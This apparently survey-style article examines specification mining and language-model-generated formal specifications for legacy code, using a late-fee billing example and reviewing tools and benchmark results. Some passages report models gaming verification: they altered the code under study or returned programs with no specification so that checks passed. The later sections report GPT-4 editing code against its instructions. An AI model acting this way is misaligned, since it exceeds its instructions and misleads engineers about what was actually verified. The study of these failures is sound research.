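A MUST belief follows directly from the code. For example, one Linux driver checks whether a pointer called `card` is null (points to nothing) and, if it is, prints an error message that includes a value read through `card`. The check implies that the pointer is null at that point, but the read implies that it isn't. One of these beliefs must be wrong, and the tool can report the contradiction without determining which.

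A MAY belief could be a coincidence. If a call to `lock` comes before a call to `unlock`, the programmer may think they belong together, or they may just happen to occur in that order. Here the researchers counted cases and ranked the exceptions with a standard statistic:

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

In this formula, n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number where the code follows it, and p₀ is the expected value of e/n, which they usually set at 0.9. A pairing that holds in 999 cases out of 1,000 scores about 10.4, so the one exception goes near the top of the list of suspected bugs. A pairing that holds in 10 cases out of 10 scores only about 1.1. Engineers start at the top of the list and stop when false alarms become too frequent.

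Checking for contradictions about null pointers in one version of Linux found 205 bugs and raised 40 false alarms. A statistical check for functions whose callers should test for failure found 195 bugs and raised 37 false alarms across Linux and OpenBSD, another operating system. The second set of counts covers only the part of the ranked list that the researchers inspected. They were not developers of either system, though many of their reports led to fixes.

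Cross-checking could help with day 30, where traces of the late-fee program can't. Suppose the reminder-letter module prints a fee notice when `days >= 30`, while the late-fee program charges the fee when `days > 30`. A customer on day 30 then gets a letter about a fee that the program doesn't charge. The mismatch doesn't show which module is right, but it gives the engineer a specific question to ask.

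### When common behaviour is correct

Except for the search for direct contradictions, these methods all depend on the assumption that "common behavior is often correct behavior", as Ammons and colleagues put it. Daikon applies it most strictly, because it discards a rule after one exception. The call-sequence miner and Engler's statistical checks tolerate exceptions and follow the majority of cases.

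The assumption is reasonable when many programmers have used the same interface independently and most mistakes cause visible trouble. A server that never accepts a connection is useless, so someone will fix it before anyone records a trace. Engler and colleagues found 55 Linux routines that treated a certain argument as an unsafe pointer supplied by a user, and two in the same role that dereferenced it directly. Both exceptions were security holes. The majority was a good guide here because it was large and the danger of breaking the rule was obvious.

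Copied code weakens the evidence, because copies aren't independent. The researchers found that programmers had pasted one mistake, using a pointer before checking it for null, into 20 places. A count of common patterns could have made it look like a convention. The contradiction check caught it because each copy contradicts itself.

A legacy business rule is often the worst case because it has only one implementation. The late-fee program's single comparison with 30 decides every bill, so there is no majority of correct programs to outvote it, and the mistake causes no visible trouble. Relying on frequency therefore gives the wrong answer on day 30. It could easily do the same for branch 47, which is rare, so a majority vote counts against it even if the exemption was intended.

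### How good the mined rules are

The largest test of mined rules in practice is *How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016), with a longer account in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues). The study covered 182 rules that people had written from the documentation of Java's standard library and 17 that a miner had learned from large traces. A monitor checked whether 200 open-source projects obeyed these rules while running about 18,000 handwritten tests and 2.1 million generated ones.

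The researchers then inspected 652 violations of the handwritten rules and a random sample of 200 violations of the mined ones. False alarms, where a program broke a rule but nothing was wrong, made up 82.8% of the handwritten-rule violations and 97.9% of the mined-rule sample. The researchers reported 95 distinct bugs to the projects' developers, who accepted 76 and rejected three, with the rest pending. The mined rules exposed four bugs, three of which the handwritten rules had already exposed. Inspecting violations and preparing the reports took about 1,200 hours.

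The 97.9% figure applies to 17 rules from one research group, so other miners may well do better. Earlier papers had reported false-alarm rates between 0% and 73.9%, but few had asked developers to confirm the bugs. Handwritten rules also did poorly, which suggests that mining isn't the whole problem. In a follow-up on 18 more projects, one handwritten rule required programs to check that a collection has another item before fetching it. This is a good habit, but 183 of the 198 violations were false alarms, presumably because the programmer often knows that the item is there, and the program is then correct without the check.

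A rule that is too strict makes the proof fail on correct code. Investigating these false alarms takes engineers a lot of time, but at least the alarms reveal the problem. The rule that only bills more than 30 days overdue incur a fee would never raise an alarm on the old program, because the program follows it. A low false-alarm rate is therefore no evidence that the rules are free of copied defects.

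How well Daikon works depends heavily on the setting. In *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (2001), Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues found its rules accurate and useful "at least for small programs". In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026), Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg checked by hand a sample of the rules it reported for real open-source projects and found that 76% were false in general. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier 95% unless the programs and their tests differed a great deal, which they probably did. Volume is also a problem, since Daikon reported more than 300,000 rules for one project.

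Pei, Bieber and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Program Invariants?*, tried to infer invariants without running the program. They trained language models on source code, then fine-tuned them to predict invariants from a program's text. The models did best when they worked through the program in order, writing down invariants as they went. These invariants were about as good as those a conventional miner finds from five traces. That is useful for old code that is hard to run, but five traces is a small sample. Daikon's output also served as the correct answer, so the models learned to predict what a miner would output, which can be quite different from what the programmer intended.

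### What miners contribute now

The most useful part of Daikon in 2026 may be its method of checking candidate rules against real runs. Arvan and colleagues, who include Daikon's original developer, kept that check and replaced the templates with a language model. Their tool, Oca, prompts the model for up to five candidate rules at the start and end of each method. It inserts them into the program, runs the existing tests and discards any rule that turns out false. Evaluating a candidate might change the program's state, because candidates can call the program's own methods. So when a test that used to pass fails, Oca finds the candidates responsible and disables them.

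Even with GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model, Oca did much better than Daikon:

| | Daikon | Oca |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled rules that were false in general | 76% | 18% |
| Real bugs exposed, out of 25 | 4 | 9 |
| Total running time | 2,817 minutes | 566 minutes |
| Disk space | 827 GB | 27 GB |

Oca can also express more than Daikon. Daikon's templates relate at most three variables, so they cannot express the postcondition of Hoare's division program, x = r + y·q, which relates four. In the Spring framework, one method converts a collection to another type unless the collection already has a suitable type. Oca recovered the rule that the method returns a collection of a suitable type unchanged, whereas Daikon reported only that the method does not change one field of the object it is called on.

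For the late fee, a model that reads the code can find the cap and propose a limit of 50.00, which all 1,000 bills will fit. It can also find `branch == 47`, however rare that branch is. Model-written candidates, which the next section covers, therefore solve much of the sampling problem. But the model can also copy `days > 30` from the code, and no recorded bill would contradict it.

Information about what should have happened makes a large difference to how useful mined rules are. *SemLoc* (2026) compares how well rules from Daikon and rules from language models locate bugs in 809 faulty programs. Daikon produced 78 rules per program and the models produced 3.4. The models' rules ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of the programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's. In more than half the programs, no failing test broke any of Daikon's rules. The gap is partly due to unequal evidence, since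 the models saw the failing tests while Daikon generalised only from runs that passed. The owner of a legacy system may have something similar to a failing test, such as an old complaint that a fee was wrong.

Miners can also generate runs instead of relying on recorded ones, which suits old programs that survive only as executables. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) does this for Unix commands. It uses a language model only to read a command's manual and list the options and arguments the command accepts. Caruca then runs the command in a sandbox under many combinations of options and files, and derives rules from what the command does to the file system. For `rm`, which deletes files, that meant 8,749,056 combinations. The resulting specifications were correct for 59 of 60 commands. Caruca normally tries at most four options at once, which covers 99.998% of the uses the researchers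 found in public scripts. It doesn't vary environment variables, so it can miss behaviour that depends on them.

The same approach would fill most of the gaps in the late-fee records. An engineer could run the program on days 29, 30 and 31, on balances around 2,500.00, and on every branch number in the company's list. These runs would reveal the cap, the exemption and the exact day charging begins. But they would still record 0.00 on day 30 as the program's normal behaviour.

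Mining the order of events also remains an active field, especially in hardware. *AutoFlows++* (2026) extracts the message sequences that the parts of a chip exchange, and mentions recent work on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) uses bad traces as well as good ones. Its algorithm tries simple formulas before complicated ones and returns the first that is true of every good trace and false of every bad one. In the late-fee example, someone who knows the policy could mark as bad the single record that shows a fee of 0.00 on a bill of 400.00 at day 30. The algorithm would then have to reject the rule that only bills more than 30 days overdue incur a fee, because that rule is true of the bad record.

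## Having a language model write the specification from code

Oca, which checks a model's candidate rules against a program's tests, can reject a rule only if a test breaks it. A verifier is stricter because it checks every allowed input. Most tools that generate formal specifications from code therefore alternate between a language model and a verifier until the verifier accepts the specification. Researchers have mostly scored these tools by how often the verifier accepts their output. This score measures how well a model captures what the code does, but not whether the owners wanted the code to do it.

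### The generate, verify and repair loop

The tools differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. The tool analyses the code without running it, splits it into functions and loops, and works out which function calls which.
2. The model receives one function, often with a few worked examples and the specifications of any functions it calls. The prompt asks for preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. *AutoFraming* (2026) adds frame conditions, which state what a function may change.
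3. The verifier checks the function against the model's answer. It may report a syntax error or a clause that it can't prove.
4. The tool sends the error back to the model and asks for a correction, or it alters or deletes the failing clause itself.
5. The loop ends when the verifier accepts everything or the tool reaches its limit, often ten rounds or fewer. If no candidate passes in full, *AutoACSL* (2026) keeps the one with the highest share of successful proofs.

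Suppose an engineer gives the late-fee program to such a tool. The context includes the reminder-letter module, which announces a fee when `days >= 30`, and the model's first draft follows it:

```
requires balance >= 0
ensures  0 <= fee <= 5000
ensures  branch == 47 || balance < 10000 || days < 30 ==> fee == 0
ensures  branch != 47 && balance >= 10000 && days >= 30
           ==> fee == if balance * 2 / 100 > 5000 then 5000
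                      else balance * 2 / 100
```

The verifier rejects the last clause. For a bill of 400.00 on day 30, the clause requires a fee of 8.00 and the program returns 0.00. The draft has found the defect, but the loop treats every rejection as a mistake in the specification, because the tool's job is to describe the code and not to change it. What happens next depends on the tool:

- If it returns the error to the model, the model will probably change `days >= 30` to `days > 30` to match the code. The verifier then accepts a misled specification.
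- If it edits failing clauses mechanically, it can make the same change without the model. Replacing `>=` with `>` is one of the standard edits in SpecGen, a tool described below.
- If it deletes failing clauses, the verifier accepts the rest. A program that never charges anyone would satisfy what remains, so this specification is weak.

All three outcomes count as successes, and all three lose the clause that exposed the defect. An engineer who uses such a tool on a legacy system should probably save and read the rejected clauses, since some will correctly describe the intended behavior and will have been rejected only because the code doesn't match it.

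The precondition in the draft's first line needlessly excludes customers who are in credit, since the program handles negative balances correctly by charging nothing. The verifier doesn't report this because it assumes a function's precondition holds when it checks the function's body.

### How the main tools differ

Later tools still borrow from AutoSpec and SpecGen, although both date from 2024 and use models that are long out of date. *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces AutoSpec, which is designed for C programs. AutoSpec starts with the innermost loops and functions and works outwards, so when the model reaches a function it can rely on the specifications of everything that function calls. After each round, a prover checks the new clauses and AutoSpec deletes the ones that fail, which stops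 early mistakes from accumulating. AutoSpec must also be given a target, such as an assertion that an array ends up sorted, and it stops when it can prove that target.

*SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has a model write specifications for Java programs. The model gets up to ten rounds to revise a specification in response to the verifier's error messages. If the result still fails, SpecGen edits its operators, replacing "for all" with "there exists", "and" with "or", `<=` with `<`, and plus with minus. It favours variants that need few edits. The edits help because models tend to get the overall shape of a clause right but make mistakes in details such as where a range ends. Conversation alone produced accepted specifications for 218 of the 385 test programs, and the edits raised that to 279. If the verifier refutes every variant, SpecGen finishes with no clauses.

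Deleting clauses early can also discard correct ones, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion*. Suppose a loop counts a variable down from x to zero, and a clause says that the variable never goes negative. The clause is correct as long as x doesn't start out negative. But AutoSpec reaches the loop before the surrounding function has a precondition on x, so the verifier can't confirm the clause and AutoSpec deletes it. Chen and colleagues' tool, SLD-Spec, keeps such clauses longer. It first cuts each function into slices, the lines that affect a particular variable, so that the model sees less irrelevant code. A language model then restates each clause in plain words and judges whether the code satisfies it. The verifier runs only after the whole function has its clauses. However, the judging model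 still compares clauses with the code, so it may also discard `days >= 30`.

*Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes SESpec, which leaves less to the model. SESpec uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. For each path through the code, it records the condition for taking that path and the resulting values. For code without loops, this gives an exact description without a model. For loops, SESpec builds templates and the model fills in the gaps.

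One example, from old aerospace software, adds up the first `len` numbers in an array. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and AutoSpec all generated the invariant that the loop counter stays between 0 and `len`. If `len` is negative, the loop never runs, the counter is 0, and the invariant is false. SESpec's template starts with the condition `0 < len`, so the model can't leave this case out.

SESpec also matches its repair request to the check that failed. In Hoare's division program, the invariant x = r + y·q is true but can't show on its own that the remainder is never negative, so SESpec would prompt the model for a stronger one. An invariant that is false on entry to the loop needs to be weakened instead. Vague feedback seems to help little. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), when a model was told only that its invariants were insufficient, it swapped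 one clause for another, so the paper's method looks for the specific flaw in the model's reasoning.

The developers report these results, each on a different set of mostly short programs:

| Tool | Programs with an accepted result | What happens to a failing clause |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 199 of 251 | The tool deletes it |
| SpecGen | 279 of 385 | The model rewrites it, then the tool edits its operators |
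| SLD-Spec | 37 of 51 simple programs, 10 of 11 more complex ones | A model screens it first, and the tool deletes it if the verifier still objects |
| SESpec | 354 of 395 | The model weakens, adjusts, strengthens or replaces it |

The counts aren't directly comparable. Of the 51 simple programs in SLD-Spec's evaluation, for example, SLD-Spec succeeded on 37, SpecGen on 36 and AutoSpec on 27. Of the 11 complex ones, SpecGen succeeded on two and AutoSpec on none.

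Fun2spec, from 2026, works at a much larger scale, on industrial C++ codebases with many millions of lines. Its developers report 85% accuracy and say it writes the strongest possible contract 60% of the time. According to *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026), Fun2spec writes only postconditions and validates them with a fixed set of unit tests, not a proof. Its 85% is therefore a different kind of figure from the acceptance counts in the table.

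### What the benchmarks have found

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduces FormalBench, the most thorough measurement from 2025. The benchmark contains 700 Java programs and 6,219 variants that look different but behave the same, for instance with renamed variables. It scores specifications on consistency, meaning that the verifier accepts the specification, and on completeness. To estimate completeness, a tool plants small faults in the program and counts how many faulty versions fail verification.

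With a plain prompt, the better models of the time wrote specifications that passed the verifier for only about 10% of programs. The best prompt raised this to 16.6%, and repair prompts tailored to each type of error raised it to about 20%. On programs with loops, success stayed below 10%. When a model succeeded on a program, it failed on 27% to 39% of the program's rewritten variants, which suggests that it relied partly on the code's surface form. Many failures were syntax errors in JML, the specification language for Java.

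SpecGen's success rate of 72% is far higher than these figures partly because Ma and colleagues gave each program ten attempts and counted it as a success if any of them worked. On average, a single attempt succeeded 60% of the time. Their programs were also easier on the whole, since most of those in the larger of their two test sets had no loops.

Acceptance rates have risen since then. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gave two widely used coding agents a verifier and up to ten tool calls per task. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote accepted specifications for 88% of SpecGen's own benchmark programs and 74% of a sample from FormalBench. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 86% and 68%.

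But accepted specifications often describe very little of a program's behavior. Misu and colleagues also reran the prompts from SpecGen, AutoSpec and FormalBench on six models, along with Daikon and an older tool called Houdini, and collected 14,936 specifications that the verifier accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the program it was supposed to describe. One combination of prompt and model passed verification on 255 FormalBench programs by returning them without any specification.

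Houdini had the highest acceptance rate, 94.2% on SpecGen's benchmark. It fills in templates and removes whatever the verifier refutes. Since the verifier never refutes a precondition, contradictory preconditions accumulate. Of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, 90.7% were vacuous because the precondition excluded every valid input.

To find out how much the accepted specifications said, Misu and colleagues checked whether each one allowed a program's actual outputs and rejected altered ones. Only 35.6% passed at least three quarters of the checks of both kinds. When the agents could see such scores while they worked, their specifications improved:

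| Share of programs with a specification that passed both kinds of check | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, SpecGen's benchmark | 60% | 75% |
| Codex, FormalBench sample | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Code, SpecGen's benchmark | 52% | 62% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench sample | 23% | 28% |

The measure is rough, as it agreed with two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications, but the gap between 74% accepted and 25% adequate for Codex is too large to blame on the measure alone. The agents ran at medium reasoning effort, so higher effort and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

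Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They gave models both the code and an English description for 164 small problems. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote a specification that passed every check for 28.05% of them. This figure probably understates its ability to write specifications, because it also had to prove that each specification accepts known correct examples. It completed those proofs for only 30.49% of the specifications that human experts wrote.

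### What acceptance measures

The verification condition, Beh(I) ⊆ Beh(S), does not include the intended behaviour. A model that achieves a high acceptance rate with strong postconditions has described the implementation well, which is difficult and useful. But its score would be the same if the owners had wanted the system to do something else.

The developers of these tools are mostly open about this. Ma and colleagues write that SpecGen targets "the actual behaviors of input programs", and they count every specification the verifier accepts as correct. Le-Cong and colleagues define a complete specification as one that states every property of the given program. By both standards, the misled late-fee specification with `days > 30` is correct, and the faithful one fails because the verifier rejects it.

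This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark. Le-Cong and colleagues checked their 700 programs by hand against English descriptions and removed those that didn't match. The remaining programs do what was intended, so a description of what the code does also describes what it should do. But such a benchmark can't distinguish a model that works out a program's purpose from one that paraphrases its code. That difference matters for a legacy system, because nobody knows where the code departs from its purpose.

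Misu and colleagues go further and rename every class `Solution` and every method `solve`, so that a model has to reason from the code alone. This is a cleaner test of code comprehension. But in an old billing system, a name like `LateFee` or a comment about day 30 may be the only evidence of what somebody wanted, and a tool that recovers intention should use it. Their quality checks also rely on the code alone, since the correct outputs come from running the reference program. For the late-fee program, the checks would record 0.00 as the right fee on day 30 and mark down a specification that required 8.00.

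SpecGen also reports a trial on 50 files from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects, in which the verifier accepted specifications for 38. There were no correct specifications to compare these with, so the result doesn't show whether any of the 38 had a bug written into them. *Seeking Specifications* (Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson, 2025) warns that specifications derived from code can obscure bugs instead of revealing them, although the reasoning model tested in that paper often described the intended behaviour anyway (see the next section).

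### The strongest postcondition

Developers of these tools usually want postconditions to be as strong as possible, because weak ones let faulty code through. The limit for a given precondition is the program's strongest postcondition, which implies every other postcondition the program satisfies and allows exactly the results the program can produce.

Symbolic execution derives it directly for code without loops: it takes the condition and the result for each path and joins them with "or". For the late-fee program, let `exempt` stand for `branch == 47 || balance < 10000 || days <= 30`. The strongest postcondition is then:

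```
   (exempt  && fee == 0)
|| (!exempt && balance * 2 / 100 >  5000 && fee == 5000)
|| (!exempt && balance * 2 / 100 <= 5000 && fee == balance * 2 / 100)
```

The strongest postcondition restates the program in another notation, so Beh(S) = Beh(I), whereas a faithful specification needs Beh(S) = Beh(R). It is therefore faithful only if the program has no defects, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

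A program's strongest postcondition includes any defect the program has. The late-fee program gives one output for each input, so its strongest postcondition allows only that output, even when it is wrong. A weak specification, such as "the fee lies between 0.00 and 50.00", at least allows the correct fee of 8.00. Proving that the program meets its strongest postcondition adds no evidence that the program is correct, because every program satisfies its own strongest postcondition.

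Better models don't solve this problem, because as a tool gets better at deriving the strongest postcondition, it copies more of the program's defects into the specification. Fun2spec's 60% is impressive as a measure of how precisely it describes code, but in those cases the specification can't reveal old mistakes.

Yang, Li and colleagues distinguish a specification from a mechanical translation of the code, and say that a specification should capture only what the user cares about. A specification for sorting a list can say that the output has the same elements in order, without mentioning any algorithm. A late fee has no such independent description. The rule is a handful of thresholds, and a model that has only the code must take them from the code.

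### What code-derived specifications are good for

Many uses of a specification, the simplest being documentation, don't require it to match anyone's intention. The three-line description above puts `branch == 47` and `days <= 30` next to each other, and a billing clerk who would never read the program could read the description and object. So the strongest postcondition may be well worth showing to someone who knows the policy, even though it's useless as a standard for the proof.

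A specification can also run as a check inside the program. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) has a model write invariants for C++ data structures in C++ itself, so that the program can test them before and after each operation. In a doubly linked list, for example, stepping forward from any element and then back must return to that element. If a faulty update breaks a link, the check stops the program at once. Without the check, the damage might show up much later in unrelated code. The researchers tried the tool on Z3, a solver that many verifiers use, and Z3's developers confirmed most of the new invariants it proposed. Many legacy systems no longer have developers who can do this.

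Code-derived specifications suit maintenance because they hold the program to what it does now, which is also why they can't find old defects. If a programmer tidies up the late-fee program and accidentally makes it round to the nearest cent, a check against the strongest postcondition will fail. The same specification can be used to check a rewrite in another language, much like the equivalence proof described earlier. A weak specification is dangerous for these uses. One that gives only the range of the fee would accept the new rounding, so the share of adequate specifications in Misu and colleagues' tests matters more than the acceptance rate.

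Generated specifications can also support larger proofs, in which the verifier needs a specification for each function along the way. AutoSpec generated specifications for six functions in a parser for X.509, the standard format for digital certificates, within a few minutes. Some verifiers also require lemmas and hints about memory layout. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models had to add such hints for VeriFast, one such verifier, and 31.4% of the results verified. The models preserved the program's behaviour in 91% of cases and the meaning of the preconditions and postconditions in 92%. Neither should change, so a tool should always compare the code and the main specification before and after the model adds hints.

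A copied defect can do much less harm in this supporting role, as long as the top-level property doesn't come from the code. According to Wen and colleagues, if a program is faulty, AutoSpec can't find specifications adequate to prove its target, and it stops when it reaches the limit. Suppose the policy requires the monthly billing run to add 8.00 to a bill of 400.00 on day 30 at branch 46, and an engineer uses that requirement as the top-level property. The model's specification for `LateFee`, copied from the code, gives a fee of 0.00. The proof of the billing run then fails, and the engineer can trace the failure to the comparison with 30.

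## What models write when the code is wrong

A tool that has only the code can do little more than describe it, defects included. An engineer can often give the model more to work from, such as a policy document, a comment or a function with a meaningful name. There is evidence that the model may then write down what the owners wanted, but also that it may still follow the program.

A model given both the late-fee policy and the old program could still write the weak rule, "the fee is between 0.00 and 50.00", or the misled rule, "no fee unless `days > 30`". The program would pass either one, but it would fail the faithful rule because it charges no fee on day 30. A model might also copy `days > 30` and misread the cap as 40.00. The verifier would then also reject the program, but for a reason unrelated to the real defect.

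### A requirement paired with faulty code

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this situation in October 2026. They took 500 programming-contest problems, each with a written requirement, a set of tests, and solutions people had submitted. From these they built 1,403 C programs averaging 33 lines, 500 of them correct and 903 that gave wrong answers. Three models received a requirement and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and had to write a specification that Frama-C could check.

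A rejection doesn't show that the specification is right, so the researchers also turned each specification into run-time checks and ran the program on up to 40 contest tests. They called a specification correct if the verifier rejected the program and the checks stopped more than 40% of the runs that gave a wrong answer. If the verifier rejected the program but the checks let most wrong answers through, they called it wrong. Specifications that a faulty program passed were weak or misled. The results for the 903 faulty programs were:

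| | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 222 | 219 | 235 |
| Wrong | 103 | 109 | 156 |
| Misled | 48 | 36 | 27 |
| Weak | 35 | 33 | 6 |
| Not classifiable | 82 | 116 | 303 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 390 | 176 |

Each model wrote a correct specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs. The figure for GPT-5.5 is probably too low, because its specifications often used extra definitions that the run-time checks couldn't handle. People who read 50 of them judged 15 correct, while the automatic method had found only seven. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the best models of December 2026 would presumably do better.

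The combined total of misled and weak specifications is more reliable than the split between them. A program that provably meets its specification can fail the run-time checks only on inputs that the precondition excludes. By the published criteria, a specification that copied the defect would therefore seem to count as weak, since it accepts the program's wrong answers. The automatic "misled" label would mostly go to specifications whose preconditions exclude some of the tests. Such preconditions can also hide a defect. For example, adding `requires days != 30` would let the late-fee program pass the faithful rule. Still, the people who read 150 specifications labelled 48 of them misled and 27 weak, so they too found copying more common than vagueness.

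### What acceptance and rejection are worth

Faulty programs passed in only 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7%, but much of this protection came from proofs that failed because they were hard. Among programs with nested loops, GPT-5.5's specifications passed for none of the faulty ones and only five of the 172 correct ones. A stronger prover would accept more of the correct programs, and also more of the faulty ones wherever a weak or mistaken specification was true of the code but too hard to prove. Since AI has made proofs much easier to produce, nobody should count on failed proofs to keep out faulty programs.

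The late-fee program has branches but no loops, and the verifier can usually finish the proof for such programs. The following shares come from Wang and colleagues' reported counts, with specifications that have invalid syntax treated as not accepted.

| Model | All correct programs accepted | All faulty programs accepted | Correct, branches but no loops | Faulty, branches but no loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
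| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 50.8% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 52.5% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 59.3% | 7.4% |

With GPT-5.4-mini, more than a quarter of the faulty programs in the same class as the late-fee program passed, even though the model was given the requirement. GPT-5.5 did much better.

If 10 of 100 loop-free routines were faulty and the model were as good as GPT-5.5, these rates imply that the verifier would accept about 53 of the sound routines and perhaps one of the faulty ones. It would fail to accept the other 37 sound routines and nine faulty ones, so only about one failure in five would point to a real defect. An engineer would have to read all 46 to find the nine. With so many false alarms, people will be tempted to let the model adjust each specification until the verifier accepts it, which is how clauses like the day-30 one get removed.

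Scoring models by acceptance can even reward them for ignoring the requirement. On the correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed 36.6% of the time when it saw only the code, and 25.2% when it saw the requirement too. One problem defines a rhombus of cells recursively, starting with a single cell and repeatedly adding every neighbouring cell. The program counts the cells with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it. With the requirement as well, it wrote out the recursive definition, which is closer to what the problem asks for, but the automatic solvers couldn't do the induction needed to prove that the formula agrees with this definition.

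### Making the model read the requirement first

One remedy is to have the model commit to a specification before it sees the code. For the late fee, it would write `days >= 30` from the policy alone, then read the program for the details the proof needs.

Wang and colleagues built a workflow of this kind, called RULER. In its first stage, a model derives the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement. In the second, it writes the formal specification with access to the code. An optional refinement step then passes the verifier's messages back to the model, while a second model acts as judge. Unlike the generation loops in the previous section, RULER can stop with a specification that the verifier rejected if the judge rates it as matching the requirement.

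The two stages alone made almost no difference. Across the three models, the number of faulty programs with a correct specification rose from 676 to 680. Refinement raised it to 799, or 29.5% of attempts, but the gain went entirely to the two weaker models:

| Faulty programs with a correct specification | One prompt | Two stages | Two stages and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 220 | 291 |
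| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 | 204 | 257 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 256 | 251 |

GPT-5.5 reached its best rate after one round of repair and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that models can't tell when a rejected specification is already right, so further repair may pull it towards the faulty code. Some of the weaker models' improvement was just better syntax. GPT-5.4-mini's share of valid specifications rose from 54% to 75%, but the share of those that were correct fell slightly.

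For a legacy system, an engineer can keep the benefit of the first stage by saving its output. If the first draft contains `days >= 30` and the final specification contains `days > 30`, comparing the two takes seconds and shows where the model changed the specification to fit the code.

### Judging the program in plain language

The researchers also tried HoarePrompt, a 2025 method that needs no formal specification. A model describes in ordinary language what holds after each step of the program, and a model then judges whether the annotated program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones with this method. With GPT-5.5's formal specifications, the verifier accepted 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones.

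Wang and colleagues conclude that formal specifications are much less effective for this purpose. They measure balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and faulty programs. HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 scores 91%, while the formal method scores 26%, far below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The formal score is so low because a faulty program counts as detected only if the verifier rejects it and its specification is also correct. Using the verifier's verdict alone gives the formal method about 61%, which is still well below HoarePrompt's score, so the conclusion holds by a smaller margin.

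HoarePrompt's approval was also stronger evidence that a program was correct than the verifier's acceptance. HoarePrompt was about 14 times as likely to approve a correct program as a faulty one, compared with about seven times for the verifier. But its approval is only a model's opinion and doesn't cover every input the way a proof does. An engineer could use both by first asking a model to compare the late-fee policy with the code in plain language, then resolving any differences it finds, and only then writing a specification for the proof. HoarePrompt used about 57,000 tokens (word fragments) per program with GPT-5.5, compared with 13,000 for a single formal attempt, but the extra computation matters less than a wrong theorem would. More reasoning didn't always help. A version that also worked through several repetitions of each loop approved 34% of the faulty programs.

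### Where models looked past the defect

Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2024) reported a more hopeful result in *Specify What?* with a much older model, GPT-4. They planted errors that looked like typos in eight C programs, gave GPT-4 the programs with no written requirement, and found that its specifications were fairly robust to the bugs.

One program, `tritype`, classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides, i, j and k. Three lengths can't form a triangle if any two add up to no more than the third. The researchers changed the check `j+k <= i` to `i+k <= i`, which is never true for positive lengths, so the faulty program treats sides of 10, 3 and 4 as a triangle. GPT-4's specification still contained the right condition, so a verifier would have rejected the program and exposed the error.

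GPT-4 didn't always do this. For a program that computes the Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-letter edits between two words, it specified little more than the ranges of the loop counters. It also recognised a binary search in a function called `testme`, but its specification required only that the result be 0 or 1. Renaming the function `Bsearch` noticeably improved the specification. The model had apparently understood the function's purpose under both names but used that understanding more readily when the name described the purpose.

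The study covered only eight programs, and the researchers judged the specifications by reading them and did not count successes. *Seeking Specifications*, the 2025 paper from the same group, partly supports the result, since its reasoning model also often described intended behaviour. Both results concern programs whose purpose a model can recognise.

Examples of recorded runs didn't reliably help GPT-4 with faulty code, even when the researchers marked which runs had gone wrong. The examples could also mislead it about correct code. For one correct program, the test tool supplied two runs, with inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), and GPT-4 wrote a precondition that both inputs must be 0 or 1, though nothing in the program required that limit. An engineer who pastes a few old bills into a prompt could get the same kind of accidental rule that Daikon produces.

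A model that detects a mistake may also correct the program itself. GPT-4 occasionally did so, although it was instructed not to change the code. Models in the VeriFast study also changed some programs, though not necessarily for the better. If a model changed `days > 30` to `days >= 30` without reporting it, the verifier could accept a faithful specification. But the proof would apply to the edited copy, and the program in production would still charge nothing on day 30. An engineer should undo every such edit and then check whether it reveals a bug in the original program.

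### Comments that catch real bugs

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) provides the best early evidence that models can formalise intent for real software. The study used 525 historical bugs from open-source Java projects, with both the faulty and the repaired code available. Models wrote ten postconditions for each of the 840 methods that the repairs changed. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the repaired version and failed at least one on the faulty version.

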